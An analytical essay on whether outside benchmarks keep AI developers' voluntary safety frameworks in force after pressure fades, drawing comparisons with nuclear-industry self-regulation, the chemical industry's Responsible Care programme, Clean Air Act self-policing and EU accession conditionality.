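# Do external benchmarks keep AI developers' own safety reforms alive after outside pressure fades?

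## The question and how it can be tested

In September 2023 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude AI models, voluntarily adopted a policy of not training or releasing models above certain levels of capability until it had matching safeguards. In an outside assessment of twelve developers' policies, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's the highest score, 34 per cent. According to Anthropic (2026), the political mood had shifted from safety towards competitiveness by February 2026, when the company rewrote the policy without the promise to pause.

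Other developers have also published risk policies and made promises to pause since 2023, while governments, independent evaluators and public scorecards have set standards from outside. Anthropic's case alone cannot show that such practices depend on outside attention, and its latest development makes it harder to interpret. In November 2026, nine months after dropping the promise, Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and on alignment (how well a model follows human intentions and values), according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. The company described the delay as its own initiative, but critics were pressing it hard again by then, and more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters that month, so the delay is not clear evidence of self-restraint.

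### Terms

An internal reform is a safety practice that an organisation's staff or leaders begin before any outsider requires it, such as Anthropic's 2023 policy. Insiders are the staff, managers or directors who argue for the reform within the organisation, such as an engineer who asks to delay a release until the security team has finished its work.

An external benchmark is a standard that outsiders set or score and that anyone can compare an organisation's conduct against. Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI built one from 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company from 0 to 100 per cent on each criterion.

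Leverage means the rewards and penalties that outsiders can attach to meeting or missing a benchmark. In *External Incentives Revisited*, Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier describe how the European Union's sanctions and rewards change what domestic politicians stand to gain or lose. A benchmark can have very little leverage. A poor mark from SaferAI does some damage to a company's reputation, whereas California's SB 53, a state law on the most capable AI models, allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own published policy.

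Conditionality means granting a reward only if the other side meets stated conditions. The European Union, for example, makes membership depend on a candidate adopting its rules. The effect of conditionality depends on credibility, which is how far the target believes that the promised reward or threatened penalty will follow. A government that expects to be left waiting whatever it does has little reason to comply. In *The Europeanization of Eastern Europe*, the published version of their paper, Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier single out credibility as a crucial condition for success.

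A reform is locked in when it lasts because undoing it would now have serious drawbacks or need the consent of someone who can refuse. Lock-in is often partial. For example, SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety policy, so a company it covers can no longer abolish its policy without breaking the law, but it can still weaken the contents.

Decoupling means keeping a rule on paper while not following it in practice. For example, the developer xAI promised in its policy to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. Backsliding means weakening or reversing a reform after adopting it. Anthropic's removal of its promise to pause counts as backsliding whether or not the company had good reasons for it.

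### Frontier safety frameworks

Most of the AI cases concern one kind of internal reform, the frontier safety framework. This is a developer's published policy on assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable ("frontier") models. Companies' names for it include "responsible scaling policy" and "preparedness framework". METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, traces the concept to its own work in 2023 and counted twelve published examples in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

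A typical framework centers on a set of if-then rules. The developer names a dangerous capability, such as being able to help a person with basic scientific training produce a biological weapon, and chooses tests that should detect it. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer must have specified safeguards ready. These might include filters that block dangerous requests and protection against theft of the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy. In a pause commitment, the developer promises that if the safeguards are not ready, it will stop developing or releasing the model until they are. Frameworks usually also specify who in the company makes these decisions.

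Stelling and colleagues found that most developers write "may consider" or "as appropriate" about major steps such as pausing. A company that has promised only to consider a pause can hardly break that promise. The researchers marked such language down, and the median score was 18 per cent. They assessed only the documents, so a company could score well without following its policy (decoupling), or score poorly despite careful work that it never wrote up.

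### Three separate questions

People who ask whether an outside benchmark "worked" may be asking whether it helped insiders win a reform, whether it helped the reform survive, or whether the reform would have been dropped without it, and each question needs different evidence.

Scholars of post-communist Europe have studied how outsiders might help insiders win. Jacoby (2006, online 2011), reviewing that literature, described three functions of outside actors: they lengthen politicians' time horizons, widen the circle of people interested in reform, and deter its opponents. Similarly, a company manager who expects an evaluator to publish a comparison next year would have a reason to pay for testing now, and a sales director might hesitate to oppose it. Kelley (2004), in *International Actors on the Domestic Scene*, reports that in policy on ethnic minorities, membership conditionality became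 more necessary as domestic opposition grew. Most of the changes were reluctant responses to incentives, and persuasion played a smaller part. If companies resemble governments in this respect, which is very uncertain, a scorecard with no leverage should help insiders mainly where few colleagues oppose them. Testing this for an AI developer would require testimony or documents from the time of the decision that show who argued for the practice, who resisted it, and whether anyone mentioned the benchmark.

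A reform can survive for different reasons than those that led to its adoption. Outsiders who grant a one-time reward, such as membership, may win a reform but then have no leverage left to protect it. A benchmark introduced after the reform cannot have caused it, but may still protect it by making retreat embarrassing. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, recalls something like this inside the company. After Anthropic published a report on its safeguards against weapons misuse, staff discussing changes to those safeguards often pointed out that the company would have to explain any change in the next update. This is one insider's recollection about a report the company chose to publish, so it makes the mechanism plausible but doesn't show that an outside benchmark has ever triggered it.

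A test must also consider whether a safeguard would have lasted without the benchmark. Safeguards that are cheap, popular with customers, or already built into the product may need no outside support. Ideally, researchers would compare the company with a similar one that nobody scored, or compare two practices in the same company when outsiders scored only one. Failing that, they can follow a single practice before and after a benchmark lost its influence, provided little else changed. Such comparisons are scarce because only about a dozen developers have published frameworks.

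A benchmark can lower the share of companies that keep a practice while raising the number that follow it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two keen companies would adopt a practice without a benchmark and both would keep it. With a benchmark, six reluctant companies also adopt the practice, and two of those six still follow it after the pressure has faded. The survival rate falls from 100 per cent to 50 per cent, so someone looking only at that rate would call the benchmark a failure, even though four companies now follow the practice instead of two.

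### Four outcomes

When pressure fades, an organisation may keep a reform in full, keep it on paper only, rewrite it openly, or drop it. Each practice has to be classified separately, because practices in the same document can have different outcomes. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards in the same rewrite that removed the pause commitment.

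An unchanged text is weak evidence that a company has kept a reform in full. Better evidence is what the company did when keeping the rule hurt its business, such as delaying a release or refusing a customer, preferably confirmed by someone with inside access whom the company cannot overrule. Companies' own records fall in between. For example, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists a February 2026 goal to build an internal method for finding ways around its weapons filters. The target date was January 2027, and Anthropic reports completing the work on 6 October 2026. Outsiders can use the dates to check whether the work was on time, but Anthropic set the goal and judged the result. Williams and Freund see this weakness in the company's new transparency measures generally.

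Showing that a reform survives only on paper requires a promise still in force and an act that contradicts it. The xAI case was easy to spot because the missing document should have been public. If staff quietly skipped a safety test, outsiders would have no missing document to notice, and it would probably take an auditor or a whistleblower to find out. Known cases of decoupling will therefore tend to be broken promises to publish.

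A developer that rewrites its safety policy openly publishes dated versions, marks the changes and gives its reasons. Anthropic keeps a public list of its policy's versions, with redlines (copies that mark the changes) for several. Stelling and colleagues argue that without change logs and reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell legitimate adaptation from weakening. Even with them, people may disagree about what the original policy required. A footnote in Anthropic's earlier policy let the company lower its safeguards if competitors were not meeting similar standards. A reader who took the pause commitment as unconditional will think the company gave up far more in 2026 than a reader who had noticed the footnote.

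A developer has dropped a reform when it has withdrawn the rule without replacing it and has stopped the practice. Archived copies help reveal deletions, which companies seldom announce. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version of August 2025 did not. Grok 4, released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of cyberattack ability. This is a borderline case of a dropped reform because the thresholds never got beyond a draft.

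### Obstacles to an answer

When a company's practice matches an external benchmark, the company may have followed the benchmark, or the benchmark may have been based on what the company already did. Few reforms begin purely inside an organisation. Karnofsky developed and pitched the idea of responsible scaling policies with METR in 2023, and joined Anthropic full-time only in January 2025. But lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union drew on company frameworks when they wrote their own requirements. SaferAI helped G42, one of the twelve companies it assessed, to write the framework that it then ranked third, as Stelling and colleagues disclose. Dates help a little in working out who influenced whom, but companies also act early on rules they can see coming.

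Pressure also does not fade everywhere at once. President Trump repealed his predecessor's executive order on AI on the first day of his second term, in January 2025. His administration later cancelled a requirement to share safety test results with the federal government, and in December 2025 he signed an order aimed at blocking state regulation, according to the Los Angeles Times in *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026). Over much the same period, California, New York and the European Union moved to require frameworks by law. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, judges that the American government's AI safety institute shrank to a minor role while Britain's became far more powerful. Some pressure does not come from governments. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that rival companies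 grow much more interested in a responsible practice once a few recruits have told them that they chose Anthropic because of it. He offers no figures and has an interest in the claim, but if he is even partly right, a practice that outlived the change of government in Washington had lost only one source of pressure.

Companies that accept benchmarks also differ from those that refuse them. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, graded nine developers. Five completed its survey. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, and all but Alibaba received failing grades, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Scrutiny may have improved the companies that took part, or companies that already cared about safety may have been more willing to answer. The survey also fed into the grades,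 so not answering may itself have lowered a company's grade. Any study of published frameworks has the same problem, because it leaves out the practices of companies that didn't publish one. Stelling and colleagues list six companies that pledged to publish a framework after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul and never did.

The cases are also not independent. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause. These companies compete with and copy one another, so their changes should not be counted as four separate observations of the same effect. Williams and Freund had worried that others would use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

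Perhaps the hardest problem is that a company may change a rule because the rule was bad. In its announcement, Anthropic attributed the rewrite of its policy to tests that could not settle whether a model was dangerous, an anti-regulatory political climate, and safeguards that one company could hardly achieve alone. Karnofsky instead puts design flaws first. Under the old policy, a finding that a model had crossed the next threshold could have forced a costly pause, and he felt enormous pressure to find that it had not. A rule that discourages honest measurement is a poor safety rule, and this argument deserves weight even though he was defending his own work. But thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers thought the company had simply broken its commitments. The timing does not settle which account is right. Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that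 he had been pushing for the change for about a year, which means he started at roughly the time federal pressure fell away.

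## Self-regulation in nuclear power, chemicals and air pollution, 1979 to the 2010s

Nuclear and chemical companies began setting their own safety rules decades before AI developers did, so researchers have had time to measure what happened next. In both industries, companies acted together after a disaster, through a body they paid for and controlled. Such a body is an internal reform for the industry as a whole, but it is closer to an external benchmark for a single plant, because people from other companies write the rules and, in the nuclear case, visit to check compliance.

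### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and US utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of the year. Jack Devanney, a blogger who admires INPO and has a low opinion of the federal regulator, writes that no law or executive order required it. He attributes the utilities' haste to the Price-Anderson Act, a nuclear liability law that in effect makes the plants insure one another, so a bad accident at the worst-run plant would cost all the others money. Joseph Rees titled his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other*.

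The institute's inspectors are experienced plant operators who know where trouble usually starts. They visit every plant, and their criticism is severe but private, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). The institute shows its ratings to the utilities' chief executives. An executive whose plant has done badly is embarrassed in front of peers who would share the cost of an accident, and can order repairs that a plant engineer can only request. This is probably how the system helps insiders most, because an engineer whose requests have gone unmet may now have an inspection report that supports them and that the chief executive has read.

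A utility that ignores the embarrassment still needs insurance. Membership of the institute is voluntary in theory, but Devanney says that a plant could hardly get insured without joining and accepting inspections. As a last resort, the institute can turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that can shut a reactor down. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) quotes Rees's description of the commission as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". It reports that the institute had twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

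How much the commission mattered is disputed. Claims Journal credits the chief executives' involvement and the private reviews, and explicitly discounts federal authority, costly penalties and public embarrassment. The small number of referrals seems to support that view, but a threat that everyone believes seldom has to be carried out. The commission was also there throughout, so nobody can say how the utilities would have behaved without it.

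It is also hard to say how much safer the institute made the plants. A year after the accident, US reactors ran about 60 per cent of the time, and by 2010 they had run more than 90 per cent of the time for three years. But running time mainly measures reliability, and many other things changed in those decades. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place, speaking for the institute, gives most of the credit to the utilities' own teams. There is also no comparison group. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an early draft of a paper on the chemical industry, point out that nearly all firms in concentrated industries usually join such a programme at once, which leaves no outsiders to compare them with.

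The institute's secrecy may make operators franker with its inspectors, but it also prevents the public from checking the results. Outsiders know of two assessments that reached the commission but cannot count the serious ones that didn't. The institute also answers to the companies it inspects. INPO has described a board of 12 chief executives and 2 presidents of member utilities, whom the members elect each year. Such a board might go easy on its own companies, although shared liability gives each director a reason to be strict with the others' companies.

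The arrangement has lasted. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) still lists the institute as joint author, 47 years after Three Mile Island. But the commission and the insurers have remained too, so the reform has survived under steady pressure. King and Lenox cite two other advantages that Rees noted: the industry had few companies, and government regulation had reduced competition between them. AI developers with published frameworks are also few, but they compete hard.

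### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent, and polls showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. Jennifer Nash, who has compared the environmental codes of US trade associations, finds such codes only in industries that the public and government distrust or think inherently unsafe. In October 1989 the members of the Chemical Manufacturers Association (later the American Chemistry Council) ratified Responsible Care, and the association made taking part a condition of membership.

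The programme had ten principles and six codes that together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes specified what companies had to organise but not what results they had to achieve. One required "ongoing reduction of wastes" without setting an amount, and King and Lenox remark that a company could have met it by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the form. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". By 2000 the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

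Campaigners soon found signs of decoupling. The programme required companies to make their health, safety and environmental policies public, so in 1992 the Public Interest Research Group telephoned 192 participating facilities and asked nine questions about those policies. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that 58 per cent responded and that 17 per cent of those, or about 19 facilities, answered every question. When the group tried again in 1998, two years after the association introduced reviews by industry peers, only a quarter of facilities were willing and able to share the required information.

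Emissions matter more than telephone tests, because a company can fail a test and still run a clean plant. King and Lenox set out two opposing predictions about emissions. Companies might improve without formal penalties because laggards feel ashamed at meetings, managers come to share new values, or companies learn cheaper ways to cut waste. Alternatively, if outsiders cannot tell diligent members from idle ones, a poor performer might use the programme as cover, enjoying the better reputation while saving the cost of improving.

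To test this, they used the Toxics Release Inventory, to which US factories have had to report their toxic emissions since 1987. Their data ran to 1996 and covered 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms, of which 130 belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted for far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They predicted each facility's emissions from its size and line of business, and scored it by how far its emissions were above or below that prediction.

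Firms that were dirtier, larger or better known were more likely to join. Members improved their scores more slowly than non-members. The gap was small, about a ninth of a standard deviation a year in the firm-level data, and it lost statistical significance when King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time. That test is stricter, but it relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss a real effect.

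King and Lenox also compared the years before and after the programme began. From 1990, non-members' yearly emission cuts grew by roughly 11 percentage points, while members' grew by about 2. They suggest that the programme may have done more for companies outside it, perhaps by drawing activists' and regulators' attention to them. If so, a study of members alone would miss the main effect of a benchmark. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade, and a company could have cited its share of that fall as proof that Responsible Care worked.

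Companies chose whether to join, so these comparisons have the same problem as the Future of Life Institute's survey. Here the bias could also run the other way, because firms that found pollution hard to cut may have joined to get help, making the programme look worse than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) dealt with this in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* by looking for influences on membership that had no direct effect on the plant they were studying. Their draft gives Dow Chemical as an example. Local political pressure over a New Jersey plant might make Dow more inclined to join, which would bring its Louisiana plant into the programme too, but that pressure would not itself make the Louisiana plant cleaner. By comparing plants whose owners had more or fewer such reasons to join, they could estimate the effect of membership itself.

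In their data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to comparable plants outside the programme. Pollution at all plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so joining set a plant back by roughly four years. The method assumes that plants in the same company don't pass on cleaner techniques to one another, which is debatable. The draft, which used a smaller sample and measured air pollution per employee, put the average effect between a 2 per cent fall and a 12 per cent rise. The size of the harm is therefore uncertain, but both versions rule out a substantial benefit.

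The same two economists found the opposite for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that the programme prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69.3 per cent. It counted work-related accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. A simpler method, which matches members with similar non-members, gave a reduction of only 0.66 per 100 plants, so the estimated benefit depends heavily on how one accounts for companies' choice to join.

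A likely reason the programme reduced accidents but not pollution is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own workers, whereas neighbours bear much of the harm from toxic emissions. Managers who wanted safer plants were therefore asking for something their employers also had financial reasons to want. The benefit may not have lasted, however. In their 2014 draft, Li and colleagues found no significant reduction in accidents among members between 1995 and 2010. They suggest that the programme worked mainly in its early years and for its early adopters, or that the rest of the industry caught up.

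### What outside certification added

*Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) reports that government rules covered 75 per cent of Responsible Care's original activities by 2002, up from 13 per cent in 1988. A practice that a member still followed in 2002 may therefore have survived only because the law had come to require it. That year the association announced that members would have to hire accredited outside auditors. The requirement took effect in 2005, and every member had to complete its first audits by the end of 2007.

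Andrew King, one of the researchers who had criticised the programme, was encouraged. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he writes that the industry resisted his findings at first, then replaced the programme's leadership, brought in outside verification and designed a system for disciplining members. He adds that his newer research seemed to show a positive effect. But the article he cites came out in 2005, when the first round of audits had barely begun, so it can hardly have measured what they achieved.

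Later studies looked at the audits directly. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They compared the change in members' emissions after 2005 with the change at other chemical plants and found no discernible effect. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made the same kind of comparison for accidents at 1,136 facilities and also found no significant effect. Members had three years' notice, and these studies would count any improvements they made while preparing as coming before certification. That could hide part of a benefit, but it probably wouldn't hide a large one.

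A more likely explanation is that the auditors certified companies for having a system to set environmental goals and review progress, regardless of their emissions. A company with modest goals could therefore pass if it kept good records. An audit of an AI developer's framework could have the same weakness if the auditor checked that the company had held its review meetings but not whether the model was safe to release.

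Vidovic and colleagues point out, however, that the association modelled its audits on those for ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. In the two most systematic studies of that standard, certified facilities cut their pollution more than others did. Those facilities had volunteered to be certified, whereas members of Responsible Care needed certification to stay in their trade association. The volunteers may have been keener to cut pollution to begin with, or an audit may do more good where managers have asked for it.

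### Surveillance and threats under the Clean Air Act

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied this difference between willing and pressured adopters. They examined when commitments to self-regulate led to better compliance practices and outcomes in a sample of US industrial facilities subject to the federal Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to do so if they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a history of breaking the rules were significantly less likely to follow through.

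Close inspection helps while threats hurt, even though inspectors are frightening mainly because penalties may follow. The two affect managers' reasons for taking part differently. Frequent inspection makes it more likely that someone will notice a lapse, whatever the reason for the programme. It also protects a company that takes the programme seriously, because competitors under the same scrutiny cannot easily save money by cutting corners. An explicit threat gives the company a new reason to sign up, which is to make the threat go away, and that reason disappears once the agency is satisfied.

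A threat can also weaken the reasons people already had, an effect known as crowding out. Suppose an environmental manager has persuaded her employer to look for its own violations because she thinks a decent company should. If the agency then warns the company to self-regulate or face prosecution, her project becomes part of its legal defence. Lawyers may want to approve what she writes down, and colleagues who helped out of conviction may start doing the minimum. Each violation she finds now puts the company at greater risk, so she may come under pressure to look less hard. Karnofsky felt a similar pressure under Anthropic's old policy.

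Short and Toffel favour an explanation of this kind, in which enforcement can foster or undermine an organisation's own motivation. But because facilities chose whether to commit, there is a simpler possible explanation. Threats may bring in reluctant companies that would otherwise have promised nothing, and their poor follow-through would lower the average even if willing companies stayed as motivated as before. If threats crowd out motivation, they damage reforms that were going well, but if they only add reluctant companies, they may still do some good, because a few of those companies will improve. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to follow facilities that had started their reforms before any threat and see whether their efforts slackened when one arrived.

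The nuclear case is also evidence against a general rule that threats spoil self-regulation. The utilities founded their institute because they feared for their industry, and they have kept it going for decades with a powerful regulator in the background. Responsible Care also began under threat. Li and colleagues cite evidence that the risk of sanctions against the whole chemical industry had risen beforehand. The two programmes differed more in how they were monitored afterwards, since experienced inspectors kept visiting the nuclear plants while chemical companies graded themselves. This comparison fits the finding about surveillance, but it is only suggestive because it covers two industries, which also differed in size and competition.

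The evidence on poor performers is less consistent. Short and Toffel's result suggests that self-regulation works worst where reform is most needed. In their draft on Responsible Care, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that the cleaner plants slackened most after joining, while some of the dirtiest may have improved a little. The studies measure different things, legal violations and emissions, and a plant can have many violations but low emissions, or the reverse. A record of violations may be a better guide to whether managers keep promises.

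These results suggest that when insiders have already begun a reform, outsiders help more by inspecting often and publishing what they find than by issuing ultimatums. They don't support doing without penalties, because every facility in the sample was subject to a law that carried them, and Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation cannot replace ordinary deterrence. None of these studies examined the arguments inside a company, so they cannot show whether inspections gave reformers there more influence or simply frightened their bosses.

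Regulators often inspect a company less as a reward for policing itself, which could remove the pressure that made it follow through. Toffel and Short's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* found that facilities with clean records that committed to self-policing had fewer abnormal releases of toxic pollution afterwards, even though regulators reduced their scrutiny. It found no such improvement at facilities with worse records. The facilities with clean records may have improved anyway, and inspectors still visited them, only less often, which is a much milder change than withdrawing oversight completely.

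## Reform before and after joining the European Union, 1993 to the present

The EU loses its strongest leverage over a country, the power to refuse it membership, on the day the country joins. This is a much sharper change than a factory goes through when it sees fewer inspectors. Eleven post-communist countries joined between 2004 and 2013. Although they are governments rather than companies, they give researchers a known date on which the pressure fell, which the nuclear and chemical industries could not provide.

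### The conditions for joining

For decades the European Community required little of applicants beyond being European. In June 1993, the member states' leaders, meeting in Copenhagen as the European Council, agreed that the former communist countries that wanted to join could do so once they met certain conditions (European Council, 1993). A candidate needed stable institutions that guaranteed democracy, the rule of law, human rights and the protection of minorities. It also needed a market economy that could withstand competition, and the ability to take on the obligations of membership. The leaders said the EU's own capacity to absorb new members also mattered, so a country could meet every condition and still have to wait.

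The European Commission, the EU's executive, turned these broad phrases into requirements it could check. *Enlargement* (Chiva, 2021) explains that candidates had to copy about 80,000 pages of EU law into their own law before joining, whereas earlier entrants such as Spain had done this afterwards. The Commission reported regularly on each candidate and recommended whether it should move to the next stage. In 1997 it advised against opening negotiations with Slovakia because of how Vladimír Mečiar's government treated ethnic minorities. Slovakia then made a systematic effort to catch up and joined with the others in 2004.

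The EU enforced some conditions more strictly than others. Candidate countries were formally required to adopt laws on equality between men and women, but the Commission monitored this loosely, and governments could tell that it would not keep them out for failing to comply. Poland and the Czech Republic joined without adopting all of these laws.

### The external incentives model

In *The Europeanization of Eastern Europe*, the political scientists Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier treat accession as a bargain. Under their external incentives model, a government carries out a reform if it expects the reward to be worth more than the reform costs it. Four things affect the decision:

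- **The size and speed of the reward.** Membership brings money and votes in EU decisions, so it attracts governments more than a trade agreement does. A reward that is many years away attracts them less.
- **The clarity of the conditions.** Governments that do not know exactly what the EU wants tend to delay, do too little or do the wrong thing.
- **Credibility.** This covers the threat of exclusion as well as the promise of entry. An EU that hardly needs a candidate can easily threaten to exclude it, but for the same reason the candidate may doubt that the EU will ever admit it.
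- **Adoption costs.** A reform may cost a government votes, coalition partners or its hold on power. It may also need the consent of veto players, meaning people or bodies who can block it, or staff and money that the state lacks.

Before the EU offered membership, the eastern candidates adopted its rules only selectively, and afterwards the offer became the main reason for adopting them.

In the original model, meeting EU conditions always, on balance, left a government worse off at home, since a government that wanted a reform would already have made it. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier later relaxed this assumption, because some governments want a reform and use the EU's conditions to overcome resistance to it. For example, a justice minister may want independent prosecutors but lack the votes. If the EU requires them, she can present a vote against the prosecutors as a vote against membership.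 A coalition partner who dislikes the idea but wants to join the EU then has to choose between blocking the reform and becoming a member.

Turkey's reforms in the early 2000s partly served the government's own aims. The AKP, which won the 2002 election, wanted to weaken the old secular state establishment, and the EU was asking for many of the same changes. The reforms led the EU to open membership negotiations in 2005. When Turks came to doubt that the EU would ever admit them, reform continued only in some areas, largely those that suited the government. Campaigners also used the EU for their own aims. Chiva describes research by Krizsan and Popa which found that activists and officials across the region invoked accession to win new policies on domestic violence, even though the EU set no binding condition on the subject. A benchmark can therefore help insiders even when no reward depends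 on it, although in this case everyone involved still hoped to join the EU.

Other scholars think that governments complied mostly to get the EU's rewards. Wunsch argues in *The Dual Challenge to EU Transformative Power* that democratic reforms driven by incentives never became deeply established, and that several former frontrunners have since been undoing them. On this view, a reform should weaken once the EU has granted the reward, unless something else sustains it.

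Both views fit into a pair of inequalities. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier describe their model in words. The symbols below simplify it and add two terms, the reform's own value to the government (V) and the cost of undoing it (U). Before entry, a government adopts a reform if

(p − q) × R + V > C

R is the value of membership to the government, which is lower the longer it has to wait. The chance of admission is p if the government adopts the reform and q if it does not, so p − q measures credibility. Vague conditions lower p, because the government cannot be sure that its efforts will count. C is the cost of adopting the reform. After entry, the government keeps the reform if

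s × S + V + U > K

S is the sanction for dropping the reform, s is the chance that the EU imposes it, and K is the continuing burden of keeping the reform, such as the risk that prosecutors will charge a minister. Membership no longer appears because the country already has it, so the EU can't offer it as a reward. Anyone who attaches conditions to a one-time decision has the same problem, as two American states did when they let OpenAI restructure.

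In an invented example, a government is considering an independent anti-corruption office. Membership is worth 100 to it, p is 0.8, q is 0.2, the office itself is worth 10, and the drawbacks of adopting it total 50. The left side is 60 + 10 = 70, so the government creates the office, which it would not have done for the office's value alone. If a neighbour threatens to veto the country's entry regardless of its reforms, p might fall to 0.5. The left side would then be 40, and the government would refuse, even though membership is still worth 100.

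Now suppose the country has joined, and the government loses 30 by living with the office and would lose 5 by closing it. A sanction of 40 has only a 0.1 chance of being used. The left side is 4 + 10 + 5 = 19, which is less than 30, so the government closes the office. It would keep the office if a sympathetic president raised the loss from closing it to 20 (for a total of 34), or if the chance of the sanction rose to 0.5 (for a total of 35). A president who could refuse outright would keep the office open whatever the other numbers were. If the EU's conditions produce only compliance, V and U are both close to zero, and reforms should survive only where sanctions are credible.

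### Single-market law and democracy after entry

Most new members broke EU law less often than older members did, even though the loss of leverage should have led them to break it more often. Börzel and Sedelmeier (2017), in *Larger and more law abiding?*, measured this by counting reasoned opinions, the formal letters that the Commission sends when it cannot settle a suspected breach informally. They compared the countries in each enlargement, over about ten years, with the median older member in the same year. The countries that joined in 1973, 1995 and 2004–07 all did better than the older members. Only Greece, Spain and Portugal, which joined in the 1980s, did worse, and at one point they received more than twice as many reasoned opinions. Lithuania, Latvia and Slovakia had some of the best records in the EU, while Poland had one of the worse ones.

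Börzel and Sedelmeier credit the conditions that eastern countries had to meet before joining. The southern countries had similarly weak administrations and faced similarly high costs, but they did not have to adapt in advance. The explanation is plausible, but in these data the EU applied such demanding conditions to only one enlargement, so anything else special about that enlargement could also explain its record. The countries that joined in 1973 and 1995 also complied well without such conditions.

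Sedelmeier (2009), in *Post-Accession Compliance in the Enlarged European Union*, tested whether the good record was only a lasting effect of the pressure before accession. If it was, the countries that joined in 2004 should have had trouble mainly with laws that fell due after they joined. Such laws accounted for about 48 per cent of breaches among both the eight post-communist entrants and the older members. He also tested whether the newcomers had complied because of a temporary clause that let the Commission take special measures during the first three years. After the clause expired in May 2007, reasoned opinions against them fell to 79 per cent of the earlier level on average. Those against the older members fell further, to 58 per cent, so the newcomers lost some of their lead, but their compliance did not collapse. Poland was the main exception, with a rise of 38 per cent.

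It is less clear why the new members complied. Sedelmeier (2008), in *After conditionality*, suggests that years of public comparison had made them more sensitive to shaming, and that they had invested in the capacity to pass EU laws. The capacity explanation has some support, since countries that built specialised offices for EU law before joining did better afterwards. Once a ministry has trained staff and a routine for handling EU laws, following the next one takes less work (a lower K). The Commission can also take a member to the EU's Court of Justice, which can impose fines, but fines are so much weaker than exclusion that Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier still find the good record puzzling.

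The record on liberal democracy was worse. Governments in Hungary from 2010 and Poland from 2015 concentrated power and weakened the checks on it. The treaties allow the EU to suspend a member's rights for serious and persistent breaches of its values, but all the other member states must first agree that such a breach has occurred. Two offenders can therefore protect each other, which made this severe sanction hardly credible as a threat. Complying also risked weakening these governments' hold on power, which depended partly on the practices the EU objected to.

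The Hungarian government conceded most where its actions also broke ordinary EU law. When it forced judges into early retirement, the Commission could use its usual procedure, and the government eventually complied. But it compensated the judges instead of reinstating them, so it kept much of what it had gained while obeying the law. Romania's government, which broke the rule of law in 2012 while trying to impeach an unpopular president, mostly met the EU's demands. It had less to lose because its hold on power did not depend on removing him. The model explains these differences fairly well, but it does not explain why the region's worst backsliding happened in Hungary and Poland.

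Since 2021 the EU has been able to make a member's funding depend on whether it upholds the rule of law. Bakó's *Enlargement and the rise of endless conditionality* describes how the EU withheld money from Hungary and Poland. But the Commission released funds to Poland before any meaningful judicial reform, and Hungary received part of its money just before an important vote on Ukraine. If governments see money released for political reasons, they have less reason to believe the next threat to withhold it.

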